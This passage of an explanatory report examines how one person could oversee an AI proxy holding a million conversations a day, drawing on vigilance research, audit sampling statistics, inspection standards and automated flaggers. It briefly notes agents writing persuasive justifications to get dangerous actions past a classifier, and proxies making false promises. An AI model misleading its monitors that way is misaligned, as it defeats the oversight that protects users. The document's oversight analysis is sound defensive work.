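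Anthropic's data on real users suggest the same thing as the trial, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. However, 62% of users have at some point turned permission checks off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Perhaps people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, or perhaps a plan contains more to disagree with. If the first explanation is right, an owner would do better to decide whether the proxy may offer refunds at all than to approve refunds one at a time.

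Readers who deliberately look for faults also miss many of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%).

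In 65 of the 71 attempts, the participant made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but these extra checks often could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

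Someone reading a proxy's conversations can make the same mistake. They may check that the proxy was polite, sounded like its owner and stayed on the subject, and still miss a false promise about refunds because they never compared it with the refund policy. Giving them a short list of specific questions for each conversation would probably help more than telling them to read carefully.

When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found it. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so slower reading would not necessarily have caught more defects. Still, the difference is a reason to be wary of meeting a daily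 target by reading faster.

Skill helped as well. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Owners are experts on their own opinions and promises, which should give them an advantage over a hired reader, but this may not be enough, since Biro's doctors were experts too.

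These results lower the earlier estimate that the person could deal with 100 serious faults a day if software found exactly those. A reader who did as well as the average doctor in Biro's study would correct only about 33 of them. The real figure could be higher, because someone who knows that every conversation they are given is faulty will look harder.

### Long sessions and rare faults

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial resembles the vigilance decrement, the tendency to detect fewer targets the longer one watches for them. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, research on it began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In the test he built, observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps and had to report the occasional jump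 of twice the usual length.

*Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people could not sustain their attention without mistakes during a test that lasted more than two hours. Researchers have debated the cause since the early 1960s. Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that observers may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or may become more reluctant to report a target.

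The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. At two minutes per conversation, the person in the running example would have read only 7 after 15 minutes and 17 after 35, with more than 100 left. The comparison with Mackworth's observers is rough, though, because a double jump was over in a moment, while a reader can go back to a transcript. Reading conversations is also less monotonous than watching a pointer. An easy precaution would be to split the four hours into eight half-hour sittings of 15 conversations each.

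People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and breaks will not help with this. Psychologists call it the low-prevalence effect. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) demonstrated it with specialists in reading breast X-rays by slipping 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the normal workflow but only 12% in the later session.

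The images were the same and the readers were experts, so the difference must have come largely from how often they expected to find something. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people miss rare targets mainly because they start to demand more evidence before saying a target is there, rather than because they lose the ability to see it. In laboratory studies this can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. Airport screeners and drivers show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

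Serious faults in a proxy's conversations could be far rarer than cancers in breast screening. Australia has about 115 cases of breast cancer per 100,000, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. If one conversation in 10,000 had a serious fault, the rate would be 10 per 100,000. A person who read 120 random conversations a day would come across such a fault about once every 83 days. By then they would have read roughly 10,000 sound conversations, and they might well mistake the faulty one for another sound one. Such misses would leave faults uncorrected and make the proxy's fault rate look lower than it is.

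People are hard to train out of this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project in which researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect rare targets. It mixed in short bursts of trials with many targets, during which the searchers were told whether their answers were right. But it also led them to report more targets that were not there.

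The low-prevalence effect may also work differently for a proxy's owner, who gets no immediate feedback on whether they judged a conversation correctly. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when people got such feedback. In some sorting experiments, people without feedback instead widened the category as examples became rarer. An owner who goes weeks without seeing a false promise might therefore start to treat harmless exaggerations as serious faults. That would waste time but be less dangerous than missing a serious fault.

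People seem to miss fewer faults when faults are more common in what they read. Evans' radiologists missed fewer cancers when half of their cases had one. Software that picks out suspicious conversations could therefore save the owner time and help them miss fewer faults in what they read, provided that a good share of the conversations it picks out are faulty.

### One commander and a hundred robots

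In November 2021, single commanders each directed a swarm of roughly a hundred robots through military exercises at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The exercises, part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, contrast with the evidence so far, which makes it seem unlikely that one person could supervise anything on a large scale. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

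The swarm consisted of small drones and ground vehicles, some real and some simulated, which searched a mock town for information and hostile devices. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. A single instruction, such as to survey a building, could send out many vehicles, so the commander did not steer each one. Oregon State University compares the job to a quarterback's, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. The software could choose suitable vehicles and let them plan their own routes. Vehicles that got stuck tried to free themselves before the commander had to help.

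Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) were above the threshold for overload. Two thirds of the shifts had at least one estimate above it. The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds.

The number of robots does not explain when the overload occurred. The longest spell of overload came on a day when the communications network kept failing. The team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to give them orders by hand. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

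Something similar happened the day before, when visitors came to watch. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload, because the commander stepped in to clear blocked vehicles instead of waiting for them to free themselves. After the visitors left, the commander deployed more vehicles, but the overload rate fell below 5%. Stress may explain part of the difference, since it raises the heart rate and therefore the workload estimate.

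The commanders gave the same explanation. They said prepared mission plans took little work once they were running, but picking out individual vehicles was tedious and prone to error. One said they were "stuck in the mud" when they could not rely on the software to allocate vehicles. So the number of interventions the swarm needed mattered much more than its size. This suggests that an owner could manage a million conversations held by a proxy if almost none of them needed the owner's attention, but might not keep up with a few hundred if they all did.

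The exercise is weaker evidence about the quality of oversight. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and other people changed the batteries, ran the network and watched for safety. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual part of the workload with a model. More importantly, they measured how hard the commanders were working but not what share of the robots' mistakes they noticed, and a commander with a comfortable workload can still miss mistakes.

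The robots were also easier to supervise than a proxy is. They worked on one mission, and the software could usually detect when one of them was stuck. A proxy may not recognize that it has made a false promise, and the person who received the promise may be delighted with it. The owner can apply something like a play to every conversation at once, such as a rule that the proxy must never offer refunds. But they can step in only when something alerts them to a problem.

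### The workload rule

The lesson from the swarm can be put as a simple limit. The number of conversations, multiplied by the share that the software escalates and by the minutes that each case takes, must not exceed the minutes the person has available:

conversations × share escalated × minutes per case ≤ minutes available

In the running example, a person with 240 minutes who spends 2 minutes on each escalated conversation can check at most 120. The AI can therefore escalate no more than 0.012% of the 1,000,000 conversations, or 1 in 8,333. This limit includes escalated conversations that turn out to be sound.

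Two minutes is enough to read a conversation, but putting a fault right can take much longer. The owner may need to look up what they really offer, write to the person and perhaps arrange a payment. The limit becomes much tighter as cases take longer:

| Time per case | Cases in four hours | Largest share of a million conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 720 | 1 in 1,389 |
| 2 minutes | 120 | 1 in 8,333 |
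| 10 minutes | 24 | 1 in 41,667 |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 1 in 125,000 |

If one conversation in 10,000 is seriously faulty, 100 such cases arise each day. At ten minutes per case, the owner would fall behind by 76 cases a day, even if the software never raised a false alarm. Owners of today's proxies could check a much larger share of conversations. At the same pace, Rachitsky could check 24% of Lennybot's 100 daily conversations, and Hussey 1.2% of the 2,000 his proxy holds each day.

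The owner can stay within the limit by holding fewer conversations, escalating fewer of them, spending less time on each or finding more time. Spending less time is the most tempting because the owner sees no harm from it. The moderators in India work under a similar limit, and their employers meet it by allowing 15 to 20 seconds per item. The figure for minutes per case should therefore be the time a person needs to judge and resolve a case properly. The owner can find this out by timing a few dozen cases without hurrying.

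Even an owner who stays within the limit may respond too slowly, because the rule only compares daily totals. If 120 cases arrive evenly over 24 hours and the owner works four of those hours, only 20 arrive while they are at work. The other 100 have to wait, many of them until the next day. That delay may be acceptable for a mistaken refund, but not when someone is in danger.

Cases also bunch together by chance, so a person who is busy all the time will build up a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is the minutes per case divided by the share of the person's time that is free. With two-minute cases, someone who is busy half the time finishes a case, on average, four minutes after it arrives. At 90% busy this rises to 20 minutes, and at 99% to more than three hours. An owner who wants to step in during a five-minute conversation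 would have to keep about half of their working time free.

Real faults will probably cluster more than the model assumes. If Delphi changes its software and the proxy starts to misstate a price, thousands of conversations could go wrong in the same hour. The swarm commanders' longest overload also came while the system was failing. An owner who uses all 240 minutes on an ordinary day has no spare time to deal with such a failure.

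Reading randomly chosen conversations takes time away from reviewing the cases the software escalates. If the owner spends two of the four hours on a random sample, the software can escalate only 60 cases a day, or 1 conversation in 16,667. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the owner can learn about a million conversations from a sample of 60.

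## What reading a random sample can and cannot show

An owner who reads 60 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious fault can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the day's conversations had one. Auditors rely on the same calculation. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, gives the example of an auditor who checks 60 items, finds nothing wrong and accepts the risk that the true error rate is above 5%. But 5% of a million conversations is 50,000, so the owner learns very little from a clean sample of 60 about whether the proxy is safe.

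The calculation holds only if the conversations are chosen at random. Software could give each conversation a random number when it ends, and the owner could read the 120 with the lowest numbers. The owner has to read all 120, including the long and tedious ones. If they swap a complicated refund case for an easier conversation, the sample no longer represents the rest.

### Why the number of conversations hardly matters

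Suppose 2% of the proxy's conversations contain a serious fault and the owner wants to measure this rate to within half a percentage point. The margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the fault rate and n is the number of conversations the owner reads. At 95% confidence, about 19 out of 20 such samples would give an estimate within this margin of the true rate. To find how many readings a margin of E requires, the owner can rearrange the formula:

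n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

With p at 0.02 and E at 0.005, n comes to about 3,012, or 25 days of reading at 120 a day.

Neither formula includes the total number of conversations. When 2% of conversations are faulty, one drawn at random has a 2% chance of being faulty whether there are a hundred thousand or a billion. The total matters only if the owner reads a noticeable share of the conversations, because the uncertainty is only about those left unread. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, corrects for this by dividing the sample size n by 1 + n/N, where N is the total. With this correction, the owner would need to read 2,924 conversations out of 100,000, 3,003 out of a million and 3,012 out of a billion. GAO rejects the belief that a sample must be a certain percentage of the population.

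The square root in the first formula is a bigger obstacle, because the owner has to read four times as many conversations to halve the margin. In GAO's example, evaluators check 100 of a supply depot's 12,000 requisitions and find that the depot could not fill 36% of them, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Checking 400 would reduce the margin to 4.8 points. If 2% of a proxy's conversations are faulty, the 120 that the owner reads in a day give a margin of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the fault rate itself.

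The rarer the proxy's faults are, the longer it takes to measure their rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is faulty, the rate is 0.01%, and a margin of half a percentage point is too wide to be useful. The size of the margin relative to the rate depends on how many faults the owner finds. They need to find about 15 to know the rate to within half its value. At one fault in 10,000 conversations, that would take about 154,000 readings, or three and a half years.

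### When the sample contains no faults

On most days, the owner of a good proxy will find nothing seriously wrong in the 120 conversations they read. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high the fault rate could still be.

If a share p of the conversations is faulty, a randomly chosen conversation is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule looks for the rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% coincidence:

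(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. An owner who finds no faults in n conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without complications can rule out only a complication rate above 3%. US food inspectors use the calculation in reverse, to decide how many samples to take. According to FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), they need 300 samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of products, and 2,995 for one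 that affects 0.1%. Even a 90% chance of finding the 1% violation would take 230 samples.

For the proxy's owner, the rule gives these figures:

| Upper limit on the fault rate | Clean readings needed | Time at 120 a day | Faulty conversations a day at that limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 300 | 2.5 days | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25 days | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 250 days | 100 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | almost 7 years | 10 |
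| One in a million | 3,000,000 | about 68 years | 1 |

Even if an owner finds no faults in 25 days of reading, there could still be 1,000 faulty conversations a day. An owner who spends half of the four hours on cases that the software escalates would need 50 days to read a random sample of the same size.

The limits for the longer periods in the table also depend on the proxy staying the same, because each limit applies to the average fault rate over the whole period. If Delphi changes the software, clean readings from before the change are weaker evidence about the new version, and a strict owner would start counting again from zero. If the software changed every 30 days, that owner could never show that any version had a fault rate below about 0.08%, or 800 faulty conversations a day.

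The rule of three gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic and says this pessimism builds up when people combine several of its results. Suppose an owner looks for ten kinds of fault and finds none in 120 readings. The limit for each kind is 2.5%, and adding the ten limits gives 25%. But since none of the 120 readings contained a fault of any kind, the rule also gives a limit of 2.5% for all ten kinds together.

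*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should instead combine the sample with what they already know and consider the whole range of plausible rates, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". An owner who tested the proxy thoroughly before launch has reason to think its fault rate is well below 2.5% after one clean day, and should use that knowledge when deciding what to read next. But owners also want to believe that their proxies are good, and this method lets that hope influence the result. The rule of three is cruder, but the owner's hopes don't affect its result.

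The upper limit on the fault rate rises with each fault found in the sample. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an American accountants' guide, gives the limit for 125 readings as 2.4% with no faults, 3.8% with one and 5% with two. The best estimate after one fault in 125 is 0.8%, or 8,000 faulty conversations a day. That estimate would be too high if the owner had also read 10,000 sound conversations over the previous weeks. Including those lowers it to about one in 10,000, or 100 a day, unless the software has changed in the meantime.

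### How many faults occur before the owner reads one

Statisticians call the share of conversations that the owner reads, 0.012% in the running example, the sampling fraction, f. Let E be the average number of faulty conversations up to and including the first one the owner reads. When a faulty conversation occurs, the owner either reads it, with probability f, or misses it and is back where they started. This gives

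E = 1 + (1 − f) × E

and so E = 1/f. With f at 120 in a million, E is 8,333.

Whatever the fault rate, about 8,333 conversations have gone wrong, on average, by the time the owner reads a faulty one. The rate affects only how long this takes. It takes less than a day if 1% of conversations are faulty, 83 days if one in 10,000 is, and nearly 23 years if one in a million is.

An unlucky owner will wait much longer than average to find a fault, with a 5% chance that more than 25,000 faulty conversations happen first. The rule of three gives the same figure. Finding no faults in one day's sample is consistent with 25,000 faulty conversations that day, and finding none for 25 days is consistent with 1,000 a day, also 25,000 in total. As the owner keeps reading and finding nothing, the upper limit on the fault rate falls, but the limit on the total number of people already affected stays the same.

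The number of conversations hardly affects the precision of the estimated fault rate, but it greatly affects how many conversations go wrong before the owner reads a faulty one. If Hussey read 120 of his proxy's 2,000 daily conversations, he would read his first faulty one after about 17 had occurred, on average. Rachitsky, who could read all of Lennybot's conversations, would find the first faulty one the day it happened. The owner of a proxy with a million conversations would learn about as much about the fault rate from 120 readings as Hussey does, but about 8,300 conversations would go wrong before they read a faulty one, 500 times as many as for Hussey. If nine helpers each read another 120, that number would fall to 833.

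### Reading more of the conversations that involve money

The owner can also lower the number for the conversations where mistakes cost the most. Suppose 1% of the proxy's conversations, or 10,000 a day, involve money. An ordinary random sample of 120 would contain only one or two of them. In a stratified sample, the owner first sorts the conversations into groups and then picks at random within each group. The owner might spend 90 readings on the money conversations and 30 on everything else:

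| | Involving money | Everything else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations a day | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Readings a day | 90 | 30 |
| Average number of faulty conversations up to the first one read | 111 | 33,000 |
| Upper limit on the fault rate after one clean day | about 3% | about 10% |

If 1% of the money conversations contain a false promise, there are 100 a day, and the owner would read the first one after about a day instead of 83 days. But a fault in the other conversations would go unread for four times as long. Dangerous advice to someone in distress usually has nothing to do with money, so the owner would also need a group for conversations with people in distress, and would have to read fewer conversations from the other groups to make room for it.

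Sorting also has to take little effort and be fairly reliable. The owner could search for prices and the word "refund", but that would miss a proxy saying "don't worry, you'll get it all back". The conversation with that promise would end up in the large group, where the owner reads one in 33,000.

When the owner reads some groups more heavily than others, they should estimate the faults in each group separately and then add the estimates. Suppose they find faults in 9 of the 90 money conversations they read and in none of the 30 others. The estimate is then 10% of the day's 10,000 money conversations, plus zero for the other group, which makes 1,000 faulty conversations a day. Pooling the results would give 9 faults in 120 readings, a rate of 7.5%, and wrongly put the total at 75,000. The PCAOB has auditors project errors by group and add them up in the same way.

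The PCAOB also wants auditors to examine every item they judge too risky to leave to a sample, such as a payment so large that an error in it alone could distort the accounts. A proxy's owner could likewise read every conversation in which the proxy offers someone more than $1,000, as long as there are only a few dozen a day.

### Faults the reader misses

All of the figures so far assume that the owner recognises every serious fault they read, which the doctors and programmers in the earlier trials clearly did not. If the owner recognises only a share s of them, the chance that a reading reveals a fault falls from p to p × s. The rule of three then becomes

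p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

The average doctor in the trial by Biro and colleagues corrected about a third of the errors. If the owner likewise notices a third of the faults they read (s = 1/3), a clean day puts the fault rate below 7.5%, instead of below 2.5%. It takes 75 clean days to put the rate below 0.1%, and on average 25,000 conversations go wrong before the owner notices one.

The owner rarely knows s, and it could fall as the proxy improves, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The owner's records would then show the fault rate falling faster than it really is.

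*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises people who assess medical treatments to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report that there were none. Reading more conversations does not solve the problem. GAO compares this to weighing people on a scale that is one pound off. Weighing more people makes the average more precise, but it is still one pound off.

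The PCAOB calls this kind of error nonsampling risk, and recognises that an auditor may check every transaction and still miss a misstatement. It also says that good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible, which seems too optimistic for a proxy. An auditor can often compare an invoice with a delivery note, but the owner has to judge what a stranger understood from a conversation.

A sample of transcripts also cannot show anything the transcripts leave out. The PCAOB warns that auditors will not find debts missing from a company's books by sampling the debts in the books. They have to start from something that would show the missing ones, such as payments made after the end of the year. The owner could likewise start from refund claims and complaints, and look up what the proxy told the people who made them. This won't give a fault rate, because many people never complain, but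 it can turn up promises that looked harmless to someone reading the transcripts.

Sometimes the software will pick a conversation whose transcript is missing or damaged. When auditors testing a company's controls cannot examine an item, the PCAOB says they should ordinarily count it as a failure. The owner should do the same, or a fault in the archive could make the proxy look better than it is.

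### Many conversations with the same counterpart

Some people talk to a proxy much more than others do, and another person's AI system could talk to it thousands of times a day. If the owner picks individual conversations at random, the estimated share of faulty conversations is still sound, however unevenly conversations are spread among people. But the owner has a good reason to read several conversations from each person instead, because once they know who someone is and what that person wants, reading nine more of that person's conversations takes less time than reading one from each of nine new people.

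Those nine conversations may add little information. If the proxy quoted a customer the wrong price once, it probably did so every time. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of readings by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations the owner reads per counterpart, and ρ measures how alike those conversations are in whether they contain a fault. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than any others, to 1, when either all of them contain a fault or none do. Suppose the owner reads ten conversations with each of 12 counterparts and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 120 readings give about as much information as 22 independent ones. The upper limit on the fault rate after a day with no faults found rises from 2.5% to about 13%.

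The share of faulty conversations also differs from the share of people affected. A thousand faulty conversations a day could mean that a thousand people each received one false promise, or that a single AI purchasing agent found a way to talk the proxy into a discount and used it a thousand times. Someone with 100 conversations is 100 times as likely to appear in a random sample as someone with one, so the sample mostly describes heavy users' experience. An owner who wants to know about people in general can pick people at random and read one conversation from each.

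If a few counterparts cause most of the faults, the fault rate can also jump from one day to the next. Twenty-five clean days show that the average rate over those days was low, but they don't help much in predicting the rate on the twenty-sixth if a new purchasing agent starts 50,000 conversations that morning.

### What auditors do when they find a fault

Auditors can accept a 5% limit because they usually apply it to a company's internal controls, such as the rule that a manager must sign each payment. A payment without a signature may still be correct, so the PCAOB expects fewer errors in the accounts than lapses in the controls. Auditors also combine the sample with other evidence. But a false promise by a proxy is itself the harm the owner wants to prevent, so the owner can use the same arithmetic but should set a much lower limit.

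GAO describes discovery sampling for things that should almost never happen, such as fraud. Evaluators decide what rate would be intolerable and how sure they want to be of finding at least one case at that rate. They then examine items at random until they find a case or reach the end of the sample. To be 95% sure of finding at least one error when 1% of 500 items contain one, they need a sample of 225. That is fewer than the 300 given by the rule of three because the sample covers nearly half of the items.

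Finding one error in a sample is a good reason to look further, but it does not prove that the error rate is at least as high as the rate evaluators called intolerable, here 1%. GAO wrongly says that it does. Its own table shows that if only one of the 500 items is faulty, a sample of 225 has a 45% chance of including it.

The evaluators might then go through all 500 items. A proxy's owner cannot go through a million conversations, but PCAOB also advises looking at the nature and cause of each error, which the owner can do. Suppose the owner reads a conversation in which the proxy quotes last year's price for a course. A text search for that price could find thousands more in a few minutes. One fault can therefore lead the owner to many others, if they share a cause the owner can search for.

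### How factories inspect batches

Factories have long used random samples to decide whether to accept goods. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the US standards institute NIST, traces the most widely used sampling tables to the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy and a research group at Columbia University worked on them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a version in 1974. The current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also covers records and administrative procedures.

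An inspector takes a random sample from each batch, or lot, and rejects the whole lot if the sample contains more than a set number of defects. The sample size depends partly on the acceptance quality limit, the highest average share of defective items that the buyer considers satisfactory. Inspectors risk rejecting a good lot or accepting a bad one, and a larger sample can reduce both risks. The method does not estimate the defect rate.

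A proxy's owner could treat each day's conversations as a lot. QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) gives a sample of 1,250 for a lot of more than 500,000 items at the usual inspection level, and 500 for a lot of 100,000. Inspectors don't need the larger sample to reach the same precision, so the table is consistent with the point that the total hardly matters. The larger sample makes their decision more reliable, which is worth the extra inspection when a mistake affects more goods.

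Reading 1,250 conversations would take the owner more than ten days. One of the standard's special levels requires only 125, which is close to the review budget. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a forerunner of the current standard, reserves these levels for cases where inspectors can or must tolerate large sampling risks.

Suppose the owner reads 125 randomly chosen conversations each day and rejects the whole day's work if any of the 125 is faulty. If 0.1% of all conversations are faulty, the proxy passes on 88% of days. If 1% are faulty, which means 10,000 a day, it still passes on 28% of days.

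The standard makes up for some of this weakness with rules that link one lot to the next. Under the Department of Defense's version, inspectors switch from normal to tightened inspection after rejecting two of five or fewer consecutive lots, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows the same two rules in the international standard. A proxy with faults in 1% of its conversations has a 97% chance of failing at least twice in its first five days, compared with about 11% if the fault rate is 0.1%. The owner can learn much more from a week of results than from a single day.

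After a long run of good lots, inspectors may move to reduced inspection and take smaller samples. The Department of Defense requires at least ten accepted lots in a row, with few enough defects among them, and steady production. If inspectors reject five lots in total under tightened inspection, they stop accepting goods based on samples until the producer has fixed the cause. The 2026 edition of the standard also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots when a producer has a consistently good record. Skipping lots this way would save the owner whole days of reading, but a proxy's software can change overnight, and the owner might skip the day it changes.

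An owner who already spends all their available time reading may find it hard to move to tightened inspection. If the AI held fewer conversations instead, a fault could affect fewer people before the owner read a conversation that contained it, but the same 120 readings would give almost the same limit on the fault rate.

The factory method is weaker for a proxy for two reasons. A factory can hold a lot until the inspector has checked it, then check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. The owner can reject a day's conversations only after people have had them. The Department of Defense also says its sampling plans are unsuitable where defects are as rare as a few per million. They work for quality limits of 0.01% or more, which is 100 conversations a day out of a million.

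The Department of Defense adds that a quality limit gives a supplier no right to deliver any defective item. Likewise, an owner who sets a limit of 0.1% is only deciding what failure rate should trigger an alarm, and is not permitting the AI to mishandle any conversation.

### How call centres sample

Call centres have a similar problem, because each call takes time to listen to. *A Short Summary of Performance Evaluation for Employees from A Local Call Center* (Jing, 2010) describes a centre for customers of a medical device company, where each worker took about 200 calls a week. The centre recorded every call, and inspectors listened to a few from each worker and graded them on a 30-point checklist.

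The centre needs a separate sample for each worker, since one may be careful and another careless. At the pace Jing describes, a million calls a day would take more than 23,000 workers, and even one call per worker per week would be far more than one person could check. A proxy's owner has only one system to judge, so they learn something about all of its conversations from each one they read. But a careless worker affects about 200 callers a week, while a mistake in the proxy's software can affect everyone who raises the subject.

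The random draw should also cover all 24 hours. Select Statistics' *Using Statistical Sampling for Monitoring Call Centre Quality* warns against checking only calls from office hours, because people who ring at other times may want different things. Similarly, someone who writes to a dating coach's proxy at three in the morning is probably in a different mood from someone who writes at noon. An owner who reads the latest conversations after breakfast would mostly see those from the night and early morning.

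Jing suggests sampling more calls from workers whose results vary most, such as beginners. For a proxy, the equivalent would be sampling more conversations on a new subject or after a recent change in the software. Jing also distinguishes between the content of a call, which someone has to listen to, and details such as its time, length and subject, which a computer records anyway. He recommends making as much use as possible of these details before having someone listen to calls. For a proxy, the content is also easy to examine, because software can read the full text of every conversation.

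## Using software to pick out the conversations a person should read

A flagger is software that reads every conversation and marks some for the owner to check. It can help the owner find serious faults much sooner than random reading does. But it can also mark far more conversations than the owner has time to read, even if its error rates sound very low.

### From a score to a queue

A typical flagger gives each conversation a score, for example from 0 to 100, that rises with the likelihood of a serious fault. The owner chooses a threshold, and every conversation that scores above it joins a queue. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of faulty conversations that the flagger marks. It also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of sound conversations that the flagger marks. The same flagger can have 95% or 60% recall depending on the threshold, so a recall figure means little without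 the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Social media platforms often use two thresholds. When software is confident enough that a post breaks the rules, some platforms remove it at once, and they send less certain cases to a human moderator. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes this practice, drawing on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. How much software can handle alone depends on the kind of fault. Fully automated tools made 99% of Pinterest's removals for spam in late 2022, but only 3% of its removals for self-harm and harmful behaviour. A proxy's false promises and dangerous advice are probably more like the second group, because someone has to understand the situation to recognise them.

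The threshold also determines how many conversations a person has to read. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for moderation staff, advises platforms to balance incoming cases against available reviewers, and notes that they can do this by moving the threshold. A proxy's owner could instead read the 120 highest-scoring conversations each day, whatever their scores, so the queue would never overflow. But if a software update caused 5,000 false promises in one day, the owner would still read 120 conversations and might not realise how many more there were. It is safer to also keep a fixed threshold and count the conversations that pass it, so that the owner can notice a jump from 200 to 5,000 before reading any of them.

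### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and AI readers

The simplest way to flag conversations is to search them for a list of words and phrases. This costs almost nothing to run, and the owner can see exactly why a conversation was flagged. But if "refund" is on the list, the search flags every harmless question that uses the word and misses a refund promised in other words.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have sorted into faulty and sound. It can pick up a promise that uses none of the listed words if the examples included similar ones. But the owner of a good proxy has few real examples of faults, since random reading may turn up only a handful a year. Ofcom also notes that building classifiers takes specialist staff and a lot of data, which smaller companies may have to buy from others.

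Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, reduced the labelling needed to train a monitor by labelling only how each past conversation ended, such as whether a customer's problem was solved. From these labels, the monitor learned which turns were associated with failure. Their smallest training set had 813 conversations. An owner could use complaints and refund disputes as labels in the same way. However, someone who is delighted with a false promise has no reason to complain, so the monitor would learn to treat that conversation as a success.

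The third option is to give an AI model the whole transcript and a set of written rules. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks a programming agent's actions before they happen, works roughly like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed instructions with three parts for the user to fill in: what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The instructions tell the model to judge what an action would do rather than how it looks. A proxy's owner could use these parts for current prices, forbidden promises and special cases, and edit them in plain English when the refund policy changes.

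Such a model can do worse when it is given more text. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, because an agent can produce a persuasive justification for a dangerous action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of dangerous actions. A proxy's flagger has to read the proxy's replies, since they may be faulty, but it can leave out any private reasoning the proxy generated before writing them.

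The options also differ in cost. In the tests by Baidya and colleagues, one check by the large model GPT-5.2 cost one to three cents, while one by their small trained monitor cost between 0.00075 and 0.0025 cents. Checking every conversation once would cost the owner in the running example $10,000 to $30,000 a day with the large model and less than $30 with the small one. The small monitor was about as accurate on customer-support conversations, at 87.4% in its best result against 87.2% for the best large model, although the large models did better on one of the other four tasks. At 87.4% accuracy, the monitor would still give 126,000 wrong verdicts a day on a million conversations.

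### Why most of the marked conversations are sound

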